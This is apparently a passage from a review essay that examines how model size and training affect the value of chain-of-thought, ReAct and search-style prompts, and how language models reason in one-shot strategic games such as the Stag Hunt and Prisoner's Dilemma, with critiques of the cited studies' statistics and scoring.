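The scores suggest that small models often failed to give a usable answer with the chain-of-thought prompt. AQuA, one of the arithmetic tests, offers five possible answers, so guessing would score about 20 percent. The smallest LaMDA model scored 23.5 percent directly and only 8.3 percent with the prompt. On StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions, the smallest GPT-3 model fell from 20.6 to 0.9 percent. Bad reasoning alone is very unlikely to produce a score near zero on yes-or-no questions, so the model must usually have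 failed to give a usable answer.

This problem also affected large models. In Kojima and colleagues' experiment with text-davinci-002, the step-by-step instruction seemed to raise accuracy on StrategyQA from 12.7 to 54.8 percent. But when they changed the ending that asked for the final answer to a plain "The answer is", accuracy was 54.3 percent with direct prompting and 52.3 percent with the instruction. In a game, the same kind of failure would appear as a forfeit for an unreadable move.

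Arithmetic errors were another obstacle. Wei and colleagues used a calculator to correct the equations in the models' chains of thought, carrying each corrected result into the equations that followed. On MAWPS, a collection of mostly simple word problems, this raised UL2 20B's score from 19.1 to 42.7 percent, compared with 16.6 percent under direct prompting. PaLM 540B barely changed, going from 93.3 to 93.5 percent. UL2 had evidently set up many problems correctly and then miscalculated, so the calculator made chain-of-thought prompting useful to a model that had seemed too small for it.

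No tool would have fixed all the errors, though. Wei and colleagues read 45 incorrect solutions by PaLM 62B and attributed 20 to misunderstanding, 18 to a missing step and 7 to other causes. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces could be cut from a 4-foot wire. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B converted the length to 48 inches, divided by 6 and correctly answered 8. The larger model fixed a substantial share of the errors in every category, which suggests that several abilities had improved together.

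### A sudden ability or a gradual one

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extrapolating from smaller models' results would therefore not predict it. Chain-of-thought prompting became a leading example. This discouraged people from trying the prompt on small models, because if an ability is absent below some size, better examples or clearer instructions won't bring it out.

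Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) objected that such jumps may come from how researchers score answers. As van Duijn and colleagues summarise the argument, exact-match accuracy gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, so it can stay near zero while the model steadily improves. Continuous measures, such as the probability the model gives to each correct token, change smoothly and predictably with model size. Long chains also make steady improvement look like a jump, because small gains in the reliability of each step multiply.

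The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that continuous measures smooth out some of the jumps, but discontinuities remain. For example, training runs that differ only in their random seed can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without it. The average over many such runs may rise gradually even though each model changes abruptly. The survey also describes abrupt reorganisations inside the networks.

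Schaeffer and colleagues' objection weakens the idea that chain-of-thought prompting starts to help at a fixed model size, but it is no reason to think that GPT-3 6.7B's losses with the prompt were really gains. A prompt can go from harmful to helpful gradually as models grow, as with the break-even point for error-prone chains. For PaLM, this change came at a smaller size on some easy tests than on GSM8K.

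The metric also matters to people who use the model. A chess player gets no credit for a nearly legal move or a nearly won game, so a gradual improvement in reasoning could still look like a sudden improvement in play.

### Reason-and-act prompts before and after training

The size comparison in the original ReAct paper is more useful than the one for chain-of-thought because it includes training. Yao and colleagues compared direct answers, chain-of-thought, actions without thoughts, and ReAct on HotpotQA. With PaLM 8B and 62B, ReAct prompting gave the worst results of the four. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning both to reason and to act from a few examples in the prompt.

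With PaLM 540B, the largest model, ReAct rose from last place to third on this test, behind chain-of-thought and direct prompting.

Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned the two smaller models on 3,000 runs in which ReAct had reached the right answer and, separately, on examples of each of the other methods. ReAct performed best after fine-tuning. The 8-billion model fine-tuned on ReAct beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the 62-billion model fine-tuned the same way beat every prompting method on the 540-billion model. At least on questions like those in the training examples, fine-tuning made up for a factor of about eight in size, so the smaller models had enough parameters to learn what they had lacked under prompting.

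In *Bridging the Reasoning Gap in Vietnamese with Small Language Models*, Bui, Do and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. They gave it elementary mathematics problems and had another model grade its solutions from 1 to 5. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on translated reasoning examples and repeated the test.

| Prompt | Average grade before fine-tuning | Average grade after fine-tuning |
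|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.58 | 4.07 |
| Chain-of-thought | 3.19 | 4.59 |
| ReAct | 2.30 | 4.11 |

ReAct did worse than direct prompting before the training and about equally well after it. Bui and colleagues report frequent formatting errors and argue that a model this small has trouble solving a problem while keeping to the labels "Thought", "Action" and "Observation". But their version of ReAct had no tools, so the model had to generate the results of its own actions. The format made the task harder without giving the model any new information.

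Chain-of-thought beat direct prompting both times with Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Part of this advantage comes from the grading, because the grader was told to mark down correct answers that lacked an explanation. The grade for accuracy alone also rose with chain-of-thought, from 3.55 to 4.05 before fine-tuning, although the same instructions capped it at 4 for answers without working. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on about 36 trillion tokens of text, far more than the usual rules for matching data to model size recommend, so small models from 2022 are a poor guide to small models now.

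There is much less evidence about how model size affects reflection prompting. Shinn and colleagues report that Reflexion improved success in the household game ALFWorld by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds of attempts, and results on Python programming tasks by up to 11 points. Those gains came from strong models, and they found no improvement on programming problems with StarChat-beta, a much smaller open model. One model on one kind of task can't establish a size threshold, but the result makes sense because a model has to diagnose its own mistake before the lesson can help.

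### Acting with and without written thoughts

Two recent studies tested what the thoughts in ReAct contribute by comparing it with an agent that chooses its actions without writing anything first. Both used models of different sizes in single-player text games. Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) tested four models in *ReflAct*, and Jung and Jung (2026) repeated the comparison with three of them in *SGG-ReflAct*, using their own code. The agents did household tasks in ALFWorld and school science experiments in ScienceWorld. Each cell gives the success rate in percent without thoughts, then with ReAct.

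| Model | ALFWorld, Kim and colleagues | ALFWorld, Jung and Jung | ScienceWorld, Kim and colleagues | ScienceWorld, Jung and Jung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 → 29.1 | 28.4 → 29.9 | 14.2 → 27.5 | 13.3 → 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7 → 81.3 | not tested | 46.4 → 53.1 | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 → 53.0 | 44.0 → 45.5 | 21.8 → 37.0 | 20.9 → 40.8 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 → 85.1 | 78.4 → 80.6 | 50.2 → 55.9 | 53.6 → 59.2 |

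ReAct did better in all fourteen comparisons, including the four with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The gain did not consistently increase with model size. In Kim and colleagues' results, the 70-billion-parameter Llama gained much more than the 8-billion-parameter one in ALFWorld but only half as much in ScienceWorld. The two Llama models are the only pair here with known sizes, since OpenAI has not published the parameter counts of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

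Some of these differences are very small. Jung and Jung's gain for Llama-3.1-8B in ALFWorld was 2 of 134 tasks, and they ran each experiment with a single random seed. Both studies also used Jericho, a set of 20 interactive fiction games. The 8-billion-parameter model won one game without thoughts and none with ReAct in Jung and Jung's test, and it won none either way in Kim and colleagues' test.

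Writing out thoughts can also make an agent do worse. Kim and colleagues found tasks that both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B failed with ReAct but solved without it. In one task, the agent had to find a bar of soap and put it on the countertop. It picked up a soap bottle from a cabinet, put it back, and then wrote a thought that sent it to the same cabinet again, where it got stuck in a loop. Writing a thought made Llama-3.1-8B commit to an action, whether or not the thought was right. Kim and colleagues measured the entropy of its choices, or how widely it spread probability over the possible actions, and found that it fell from 1.23 without thoughts to 0.30 with them.

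Kim and colleagues therefore developed ReflAct, a prompt that instructs the model to describe its current state in relation to the goal before it acts. Despite its name, ReflAct is a reason-and-act prompt, not a reflection prompt. Averaged over all their tests, it improved on acting without thoughts by 19 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 17 for Llama-3.1-70B, 19 for GPT-4o-mini and 15 for GPT-4o. In ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 60.5 percent of tasks with ReflAct, more than Llama-3.1-70B did without thoughts.

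That result held up poorly when Jung and Jung ran ReflAct on the same 8-billion-parameter model. It succeeded in 35.8 percent of ALFWorld tasks, nearly 25 percentage points below the earlier result. It still beat ReAct, but the gap between the two implementations of ReflAct is several times larger than ReAct's advantage over acting without thoughts. Differences in the prompt examples may partly explain this gap. The examples in the ReflAct prompt contained reflections written by GPT-4o-mini, and *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* attributes success in ALFWorld more to the examples than to the thoughts or their content.

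Jung and Jung's own method has the model plan four sub-goals, then reflect at each step on the current one. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model to 50.7 percent in ALFWorld, 14.9 points above their result for ReflAct. GPT-4o, which started at 89.6 percent, gained only 0.7 points. With ReflAct, the game could not interpret or carry out more than 70 percent of the 8-billion model's actions in the last third of the ScienceWorld tasks. Sub-goals cut this to about 50 percent.

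More guidance sometimes hurt the small model. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote a plan at the start and did not reflect on it later, it reached 11.8 percent in ScienceWorld, slightly below its result without any thoughts. Jung and Jung also told the planner to name the physical operation each task required, such as heating a substance to melt it. This raised GPT-4o's success on the relevant tasks by up to 16.7 points, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.6 points when it wrote a single plan. They explain that the smaller model could not turn the extra rule into steps in the right order. Evidently, a small model can benefit from written thoughts and still fail to use a more complicated prompt.

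### Prompts that ask for a search

With the most demanding prompts, a model must explore several possibilities, as players must in many games. *StyleBench* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five reasoning styles on 15 open models with 270 million to 120 billion parameters. One style was ordinary chain-of-thought, two used shorter notes, and two used something like a search, with branches or backward checks. The five tests covered school mathematics, competition mathematics, logic, common sense and the Game of 24.

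The search-like prompts helped only in models with more than 15 billion parameters, and mainly on competition mathematics and the Game of 24. In smaller models they were no better than simpler prompts and sometimes worse. Ordinary chain-of-thought had the highest average accuracy on GSM8K in every size group. Guo and colleagues found that small models tended to settle on a wrong answer early. These models did not consistently use more tokens than large ones on the hard problems and often stopped before reaching their token limit, so raising it would probably not have helped much.

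StyleBench did not include direct prompting as a baseline, so although it can show that branching prompts suit small models less well than step-by-step ones, it can't show that a small model would do better with no reasoning prompt. Its "tree of thought" was also a single prompt that told the model to imagine three experts working together. In the original tree-of-thoughts method, an outside program did a large part of the work by keeping track of the branches.

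Some of the failures again look like formatting problems. The prompts asked for a "final numerical answer" in a box even for multiple-choice questions whose answers were letters. Guo and colleagues report that models with 5 to 15 billion parameters averaged about 6 percent at best on the commonsense questions, far below the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options. But in another of their experiments, Qwen-7B-Instruct scored between 73 and 81 percent on the same test. If the Qwen-7B in the medium group is the same model, a score in that range would by itself have raised the four-model average to at least 18 percent.

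One case study is also scored incorrectly. Guo and colleagues credited Qwen-3B for answering that 2, 2, 7 and 10 cannot make 24, although a larger model had found the solution (10 ÷ 2 + 7) × 2. That error made Qwen-3B look like the most successful of the five models compared. The general pattern for search-like prompts is plausible, but the exact accuracies of small models in this study deserve little weight.

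Its results for Qwen-7B-Instruct still show how much small models have improved. With chain-of-thought, the model solved 92.4 percent of GSM8K, compared with 56.9 percent for PaLM 540B in 2022. Guo and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to teach it which style to choose for each problem. This raised its average over the five tests to 58.8 percent, from 54.0 percent with the best fixed style, and its score on the Game of 24 from 24.4 to 34.4 percent. Supervised training on examples of good choices did not produce such a gain.

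### Models that already reason

An instruction to think step by step has less effect on a model that has already learned to write long chains by itself. The best evidence on this is indirect because it compares models and settings rather than prompts. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, tested 53 models on 14 elementary tasks, such as adding a list of numbers or finding its median. Microsoft's Phi-4 family includes ordinary and reasoning versions of the same size.

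| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 54.6% | 292 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 3.8 billion | 70.2% | 3,172 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 78.9% | 379 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 72.2% | 6,066 |

Training in reasoning raised the smaller model's score by nearly 16 points and lowered the larger one's by almost 7, the reverse of the 2022 pattern. The ordinary Phi-4 already wrote 379 tokens per answer, so it was probably doing some reasoning, and sixteen times as much text did not help it with tasks this simple. Srivastava and colleagues also found that OpenAI's GPT-5 and o-series models were no more accurate at medium or high reasoning effort than at low effort.

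If a higher effort setting doesn't improve results, a sentence asking for more reasoning probably won't improve them much either. But low effort still includes some reasoning, and more reasoning may help on harder tasks, as Qwen3.5's higher index score with its thinking mode on suggests.

Limits on output length can also lower the accuracy of reasoning models. When Srivastava and colleagues allowed only 1,024 tokens per answer, accuracy fell in one case from 72 to 44 percent. Giving every model the same short limit may therefore cut off the reasoning models before they answer.

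High scores on word problems don't guarantee reliable steps. Some models in the Qwen2.5 family solved over 95 percent of GSM8K but scored below 75 percent on these elementary tasks. Larger models were not always better at them. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy rose from 50.0 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 81.9 percent at 4 billion and 86.5 percent at 14 billion, then fell to 84.1 percent at 32 billion.

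Even among models that have learned to reason, larger ones still do better on harder problems. *Where Larger Models Excel* (Lin and Huang, 2026) compared reasoning models from the same families on tests of mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. Qwen3-32B averaged 65.8 percent and Qwen3-8B 59.4 percent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B averaged 66.9 percent and GPT-OSS-20B 59.5 percent. Models four to six times larger scored about 6 to 7 points higher, a much smaller gap than the one between success and failure that the early studies had suggested.

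Lin and Huang also examined about a hundred questions per family on which the larger model was consistently better. They conclude that larger models more often turn the conditions of a problem into explicit constraints, use them to rule out possibilities and check intermediate results, while smaller models rely more on trial and error. This would matter in a game, where a player has to discard moves that an opponent can refute. However, Lin and Huang used a language model to compare the chains of thought, told it which one was correct and asked it to explain why that one had succeeded. It may have attributed a better method to the larger models when they had only made fewer mistakes.

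## Controlled experiments with one-shot games

In a one-shot game, each player chooses only once, so a model has to predict the others' choices from the rules and payoffs rather than from earlier rounds. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that most studies of strategic behaviour gave ordinary language models a game as a script, without tools or added reasoning, and that recent work on reasoning models complicates their findings.

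### Levels of reasoning

Suppose many people each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone picks at random, the average will be about 50, so a player who expects this should pick two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A player who expects the others to reason that way should pick 22.2, and one who expects the others to pick 22.2 should pick 14.8.

Level-k reasoning describes players by how many of these steps they take. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others. A level-1 player responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on, so a level-k player picks 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. As k increases, the guesses approach 0, which is the Nash equilibrium.

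When players try to guess two-thirds of the average, a guess of 0 usually loses. If the others average 30, the winning guess is about 20, which lies between levels 2 and 3. The best player thinks about one step further than everyone else, and each step beyond that makes the guess worse. An experiment that shows deeper reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily show better play.

In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 coins and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one coin less than the other gets 20 extra. Asking for 20 requires no thought about the opponent, 19 is the best reply to 20, and 18 is the best reply to 19. In equilibrium, players randomise over requests from 15 to 20. A player who reasons nine steps ahead asks for 11 and earns 11 coins against an equilibrium opponent, 9 fewer than by asking for 20.

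*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) uses versions of both games, and a third guessing game, to estimate how many steps of reasoning language models take. It reports that standard models that predate the first reasoning models lacked strategic reasoning of their own, but some later standard models had it. This suggests that how developers train a model matters, although the older and newer models also differ in many other ways. The games are also famous, so a model may remember the usual answers from textbooks.

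### Estimating depth from a payoff table

In a number-guessing game, a player's guess reveals their level of reasoning almost directly. In a payoff table with two or three actions, players at several levels may choose the same action, so researchers have to estimate the level statistically. Jia, Yuan and colleagues did this for 22 models and 13 games in *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025). They asked each model for its choice 30 times per game, then estimated the average number of reasoning steps, τ (tau), that best explained how often it chose each action.

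Their statistical model makes three assumptions. Levels follow a Poisson distribution, so the share of players at level k is

fₖ = τᵏ e^(−τ) / k!

If τ is 1, for example, 37 percent of players are at level 0, another 37 percent at level 1, 18 percent at level 2 and 8 percent higher. A level-k player also believes that the others are a mixture of all the lower levels, in these proportions. Finally, players make mistakes, and make fewer of them when a mistake would cost more. The probability that a level-k player chooses action a is

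P(a) = exp(γk · U(a)) / Σ exp(γk · U(b))

where U(a) is the payoff the player expects from a, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The number γ (gamma) sets how strongly payoffs influence choices. At level 0, every exponent is zero, so all actions are equally likely.

One of the 13 games was the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

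| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 8, 8 | 0, 7 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 7, 0 | 5, 5 |

In an example where τ and γ are both 1, a level-1 player expects the other hunter to choose at random, so stag is worth 4 on average and hare 6, and the formula gives an 88 percent chance of choosing hare. A level-2 player believes the other hunter is equally likely to be at level 0 or level 1, and so expects them to choose hare 69 percent of the time. Hare is then worth 5.6 and stag 2.5, and the level-2 player almost always chooses hare. Across all levels, 77 percent of choices are hare. The estimation reverses this calculation by searching for the τ and γ that make the observed frequencies most probable.

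### What the estimate can and cannot detect

In this Stag Hunt, every level above 0 prefers hare, so no values of τ and γ can predict that players choose stag more than half the time. If a language model hunted stag in all 30 trials, it would earn 8 points each time against a copy of itself, more than either player earns when both hunt hare. Yet its best-fitting γ would be zero, the same as for a model that chose at random.

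In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every level above 0 prefers to defect, so a high τ there means only that the model defects consistently. Small differences in the number of defections also change τ a lot. If γ is large, 28 defections out of 30 give a τ of about 2.0, 29 give about 2.7, and 30 give no finite value.

Different combinations of τ and γ can also predict the same behaviour. The Stag Hunt players above choose hare 77 percent of the time when τ and γ are both 1. They would choose it just as often if τ were 0.78 and everyone above level 0 always took the better action. A symmetric game with two actions yields only one frequency, which isn't enough to determine both parameters.

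The problem is worst when γ is zero, because then players at every level choose at random and τ has no effect on the predictions. The tables in Jia and colleagues give a γ of zero for GLM-4 and DeepSeek-V2.5 in 12 of the 13 games. The tables still list τ values for those games, from about 0.2 to 1.5, but these values do not measure anything.

At least one pair of published figures is also inconsistent. OpenAI's o1-preview has a τ of 0.143 in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, which would mean 87 percent of its choices were random. But the reported likelihood for the same game indicates an almost perfect fit, which is impossible at that τ. The "high-punishment" version also isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a row player facing a defector does better by cooperating (0) than by defecting (−5).

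Some broad patterns may hold despite these problems. Reasoning models had the highest τ, or tied for it, in 12 of the 13 games. o1-preview, o3-mini or DeepSeek-R1 led or tied in 11 of these, and QwQ-32B did in the other. The exception was the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where Granite-3.1-3B-MoE came first with only about 3 billion parameters. This fits the view that defecting consistently takes little reasoning.

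### Adding a chain-of-thought prompt

Jia and colleagues' direct prompt told the models to give only the number of the row they picked, without "any thinking process". The chain-of-thought version asked for an analysis of the possible outcomes and a step-by-step explanation before the answer. They gave this prompt to 13 models, two of which, QwQ-32B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, were already reasoning models. The table counts the games in which τ went up or down. Three comparisons are missing because the chain-of-thought estimate did not converge.

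| Model | Parameters | τ rose | τ fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.1-3B-MoE | 3 billion | 3 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 6 | 7 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 8 | 5 |
| GLM-4-9B | 9 billion | 5 | 8 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 20 billion | 9 | 4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 27 billion | 5 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 9 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 236 billion | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 billion | 3 | 10 |
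| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | not public | 9 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not public | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | not public | 4 | 8 |

Overall, τ rose 81 times and fell 85 times, about as expected if the prompt had no consistent effect on the estimates.

The prompt's effect also shows no steady trend with model size. τ rose 22 times and fell 30 times in the four models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, rose 23 times and fell 16 times in the three with 20 to 32 billion, and rose 20 times and fell 18 times in the three known to be larger. The two Llama models are the cleanest comparison, and the larger one did worse with the prompt.

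Some individual results are less striking than they look. A fair coin tossed 13 times splits at least as unevenly as 10 to 3 about 9 percent of the time, so one such result among the ten models with complete data would be unremarkable. Three models had such a result, but one of them was DeepSeek-V2.5, whose baseline values of τ were meaningless in all but one game.

An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, argues from the same figures that chain-of-thought prompting helps models whose strategic reasoning is weak and can distract those that already reason well. If this were true, it would reverse the usual belief that chain-of-thought helps large models more than small ones, at least where the small models are the weak reasoners.

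The results seem at first to support the claim. In 39 of the comparisons, τ was below 0.5 under direct prompting, and in 32 of those it rose with the chain-of-thought prompt.

But very low estimates tend to rise on a second measurement even if nothing has changed, because a low value from 30 noisy choices is often partly bad luck, which is unlikely to recur. This effect, called regression to the mean, can be tested by reversing the comparison and starting with low estimates under chain-of-thought prompting. In 38 comparisons, τ was below 0.5 with the chain-of-thought prompt, and in 35 of these it was higher under direct prompting. The earlier version's reasoning would therefore imply that removing the prompt helps weak reasoners even more reliably than adding it.

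The figures therefore don't show that weak reasoners gain most. A better test would measure each model twice under direct prompting, use the first result to pick out the weak reasoners, and compare the second result with the one under chain-of-thought. The final version of the paper drops the claim and describes the prompt's effect as mixed.

The paper argues that longer reasoning is not better reasoning, based on o1-preview, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. In the basic competitive game, o1-preview wrote the least, about 7,700 tokens on average, and had the highest τ. In the Stag Hunt, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the least, about 1,800 tokens, and tied for the highest τ with o3-mini, which wrote more than three times as much. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, o3-mini wrote the most and had the highest τ. Three models in three games are too few to settle whether longer reasoning helps.

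The study also includes models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B had a higher τ than the ordinary version in 4 games and a lower τ in 7. Its gains came mostly in games with hidden information, and it did worse in all three competitive games.

### Bias towards a label or a position

An older experiment tested whether models respond to the game or to the way the prompt presents it, without estimating depth. In *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024) used a Stag Hunt and a Prisoner's Dilemma with the actions labelled only A and B. They varied which label came first, which label meant cooperation, and whether the prompt told each player to prioritise its own gain or the common gain. This produced 16 versions of each game, each run 100 times, with direct and with chain-of-thought prompting.

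The researchers looked for three biases. A model with a positional bias favours the label in a certain position. A model with a payoff bias goes for the largest possible payoff, even when the other player is unlikely to make the move that would allow it. A model with a behavioural bias favours a certain label when given an instruction such as "prioritise your own gain", whatever that label stands for in the game.

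Llama-3-8B was an extreme case. Under direct prompting, it almost always answered A when told to prioritise its own gain. When told to prioritise the common gain, it picked whichever label came first. Switching the payoffs between A and B did not change its answers.

Herr and colleagues measured how much a model's bias hurt its accuracy by comparing its accuracy when the bias favoured the correct action with its accuracy when the bias worked against it. The table shows the gap in percentage points, first under direct prompting and then with chain-of-thought.

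| Model | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.5 → 29.5 | 36.9 → 19.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 23.3 → 26.9 | 4.8 → 27.8 |
| GPT-4o | 33.7 → 33.6 | 36.2 → 31.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.4 → 22.4 | 33.3 → 14.0 |

Chain-of-thought prompting reduced the gap in three of the four models, though only slightly in GPT-4o. The biggest reductions were in Llama-3-8B, the only one with a public parameter count. A smaller gap alone would not prove better play, since a model choosing at random would have no gap. But accuracy also rose with the prompt in most of Herr and colleagues' experiments, including those in which the bias worked against the correct answer. In these experiments, writing out the payoffs apparently led a small model to take them into account.

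By contrast, Herr and colleagues report that the prompt increased the effect of GPT-4-Turbo's biases by 247 percent, but this figure averages increases of 15 percent in the Stag Hunt and 479 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The latter is so large mainly because the gap started at only 4.8 points.

GPT-4-Turbo's written reasoning was sometimes plainly wrong. In one Prisoner's Dilemma transcript, it correctly noted that choosing A would earn 3 points if the other player chose B, but then rejected A because A "risks getting 0 points if the opponent chooses B". With chain-of-thought, its rate of cooperation in this game rose from 43 to 69 percent, while GPT-4o's fell from 72 to 60 percent.

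Part of GPT-4-Turbo's poor result may come from the scoring. Herr and colleagues counted defection as the correct action in three-quarters of the Prisoner's Dilemma versions, including those in which the model was to prioritise the common gain and the other player its own. If the other player defects, the two players earn 3 points in total when the model cooperates and 2 when it defects. The model should therefore cooperate to maximise the common gain, but the scoring counts cooperation as an error.

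In the same experiment, GPT-4o's biases remained when the prompt presented the game as bullet points or code, but weakened when the prompt named the game. GPT-4o's training data probably included both games and their solutions, so an experiment that names the Prisoner's Dilemma may partly measure memorization.

These results are mainly of historical interest, since all four models date from 2024 or earlier. They still show that a model with 8 billion parameters can benefit from a chain-of-thought prompt in a game.

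### Prompts that supply the strategy

These two studies prompted the model to reason but did not specify how. In *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023) also tried prompts that demonstrated a complete method. They used a program to solve simple games and write out each step, then included two of these solutions in the prompt as examples.

In one example, the players are called Gopher and Bob, and the model has to choose for Gopher.

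| | Bob plays b1 | Bob plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Gopher plays a1** | 8, 7 | 6, 5 |
| **Gopher plays a2** | 4, 3 | 2, 1 |

The written solution first averages Bob's payoffs. He gets (7 + 3) / 2 = 5 from b1 and (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 from b2, so he will play b1. Given b1, Gopher gets 8 from a1 and 4 from a2, so Gopher should play a1. In the terms used above, Bob is a level-1 player and Gopher responds at level 2. (Gandhi and colleagues number the levels differently and call a player like Bob level-0.)

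The experiments tested OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on games with new payoffs. The simultaneous games were of seven types, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken, with five versions of each. The table shows how often the model found the best response.

| Prompt | Simultaneous games | Sequential games | Two-stage games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no examples | 29% | 60% | 30% |
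| Direct, two examples | 37% | 71% | 27% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 49% | 54% | 37% |
| Two examples with the full method | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Instructing the model to think step by step improved on direct prompting by 20 points in the simultaneous games, but the result was still about what random choice between the two actions would achieve. The same instruction made results slightly worse in the sequential games, in which one player sees the other's move before choosing. The full method solved nearly all the games.

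Both main parts of the method helped. The model solved all 35 simultaneous games with the complete examples, 23 when the examples left out the search through possible actions, and 31 when they left out the explanation of what each player values. The method also worked for new goals. When the model had to help the other player get the highest reward, it succeeded in one of 35 games with direct prompting and no examples, and in all 35 with the full method.

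For larger tables, the prompt became too long and accuracy dropped. Gandhi and colleagues solved this by letting the model send parts of the problem to fresh copies of itself and use a simple calculator. They also tested the model against an opponent who anticipates its first line of reasoning. The model found the best response in 77 percent of games when it stopped at its first answer, and in every game when that answer went to a second copy that reasoned one step further.

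K-Level Reasoning, a prompting method that Zhang, Mao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the same kind of recursion. The model first predicts what opponents would do if they took fewer steps of reasoning, then responds to that prediction. Someone still has to choose the number of steps, and taking one too many can lose the two-thirds game. Jia and colleagues object that such approaches rely on fixed assumptions about the type of opponent.

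This is the same issue as teaching a model the binary method for Nim. The examples show the model that it should predict the other player's action and how to calculate it. Gandhi and colleagues also specified the type of opponent in the prompt. Their results show that a language model can carry out a strategic procedure and apply it to new payoffs, but not that it would find the procedure on its own.

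How well a model followed the procedure depended on more than its size.

| Model | Simultaneous games, direct with two examples | Simultaneous games, full method | Three-player games, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-curie-001 | 77% | 77% | not tested |
| text-davinci-002 | 49% | 80% | 27% |
| text-davinci-003 | 66% | 100% | 66% |
| code-davinci-002 | 37% | 100% | 100% |

The small model, text-curie-001, which researchers presume to have 6.7 billion parameters, gained nothing from the full method. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments for a size effect. But the model's score of 77 percent with the ordinary examples is hard to interpret, because it was higher than the scores of all three larger models. The full method raised the small model's accuracy on two of four other goals and lowered it on the other two.

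Of the other three models, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003 from text-davinci-002. They presumably have the same number of parameters, yet with the same method code-davinci-002 solved 100 percent of the three-player games, text-davinci-002 solved 27 percent and text-davinci-003 solved 66 percent. Training after the first stage evidently affected how well a model could use the prompt, and here more of it didn't always help.

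### Games that call for randomising

None of these three studies directly tests whether written reasoning helps a model randomise. In Herr and colleagues' games, the players can reach an equilibrium without randomising. Gandhi and colleagues included a version of Matching Pennies, a game in which both players randomise in equilibrium. But their prompt described the opponent's method, so the model could calculate the opponent's move and had a single best reply.

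Jia and colleagues' competitive games do call for randomising. This is the basic one.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 0** | 10 for Row, −10 for Column | 0 for Row, 5 for Column | −5 for Row, 8 for Column |
| **Row 1** | −10 for Row, 10 for Column | 5 for Row, 0 for Column | 8 for Row, −5 for Column |
| **Row 2** | 0 for both | 5 for Row, −5 for Column | −5 for Row, 5 for Column |

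In every cell, at least one player would gain by switching. For example, if Row plays row 0, Column prefers column 2. Row then prefers row 1, Column responds with column 0, and Row goes back to row 0. In equilibrium, Row plays rows 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of about 37, 49 and 13 percent.

In this game, the chain-of-thought prompt raised τ from 1.13 to 4.26 for Claude 3 Opus and lowered it from 1.54 to 0.51 for GPT-4o. Jia and colleagues explain the difference with a transcript from each model. In their view, Claude began with a suitable strategy and corrected its own mistakes, while GPT-4o wrongly assumed that the opponent wanted to minimise its payoff.

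Yet the two transcripts contain nearly the same reasoning. Claude, playing Row, also assumed that the opponent wanted to minimise Claude's payoff. It found that rows 0 and 2 both risk a loss of 5, and chose row 0 for its higher maximum. GPT-4o, playing Column, found that columns 1 and 2 both risk a loss of 5, and chose column 2 for its higher average. The transcripts therefore do not show why one estimate rose and the other fell.

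Both models also looked only for a single safest action, although the safest strategy is to choose randomly between two. Row 0 can lose 5 points every time to an opponent who expects it. A player who picks row 0 with probability 6/11 and row 1 with probability 5/11 is guaranteed an average of at least 0.9 points against any opponent. Neither model considered such a mixture in its chain of thought. Jia and colleagues found similar reasoning in nearly every transcript they took from o1-preview, which compared the worst outcome of each action and chose the action whose worst outcome was best.

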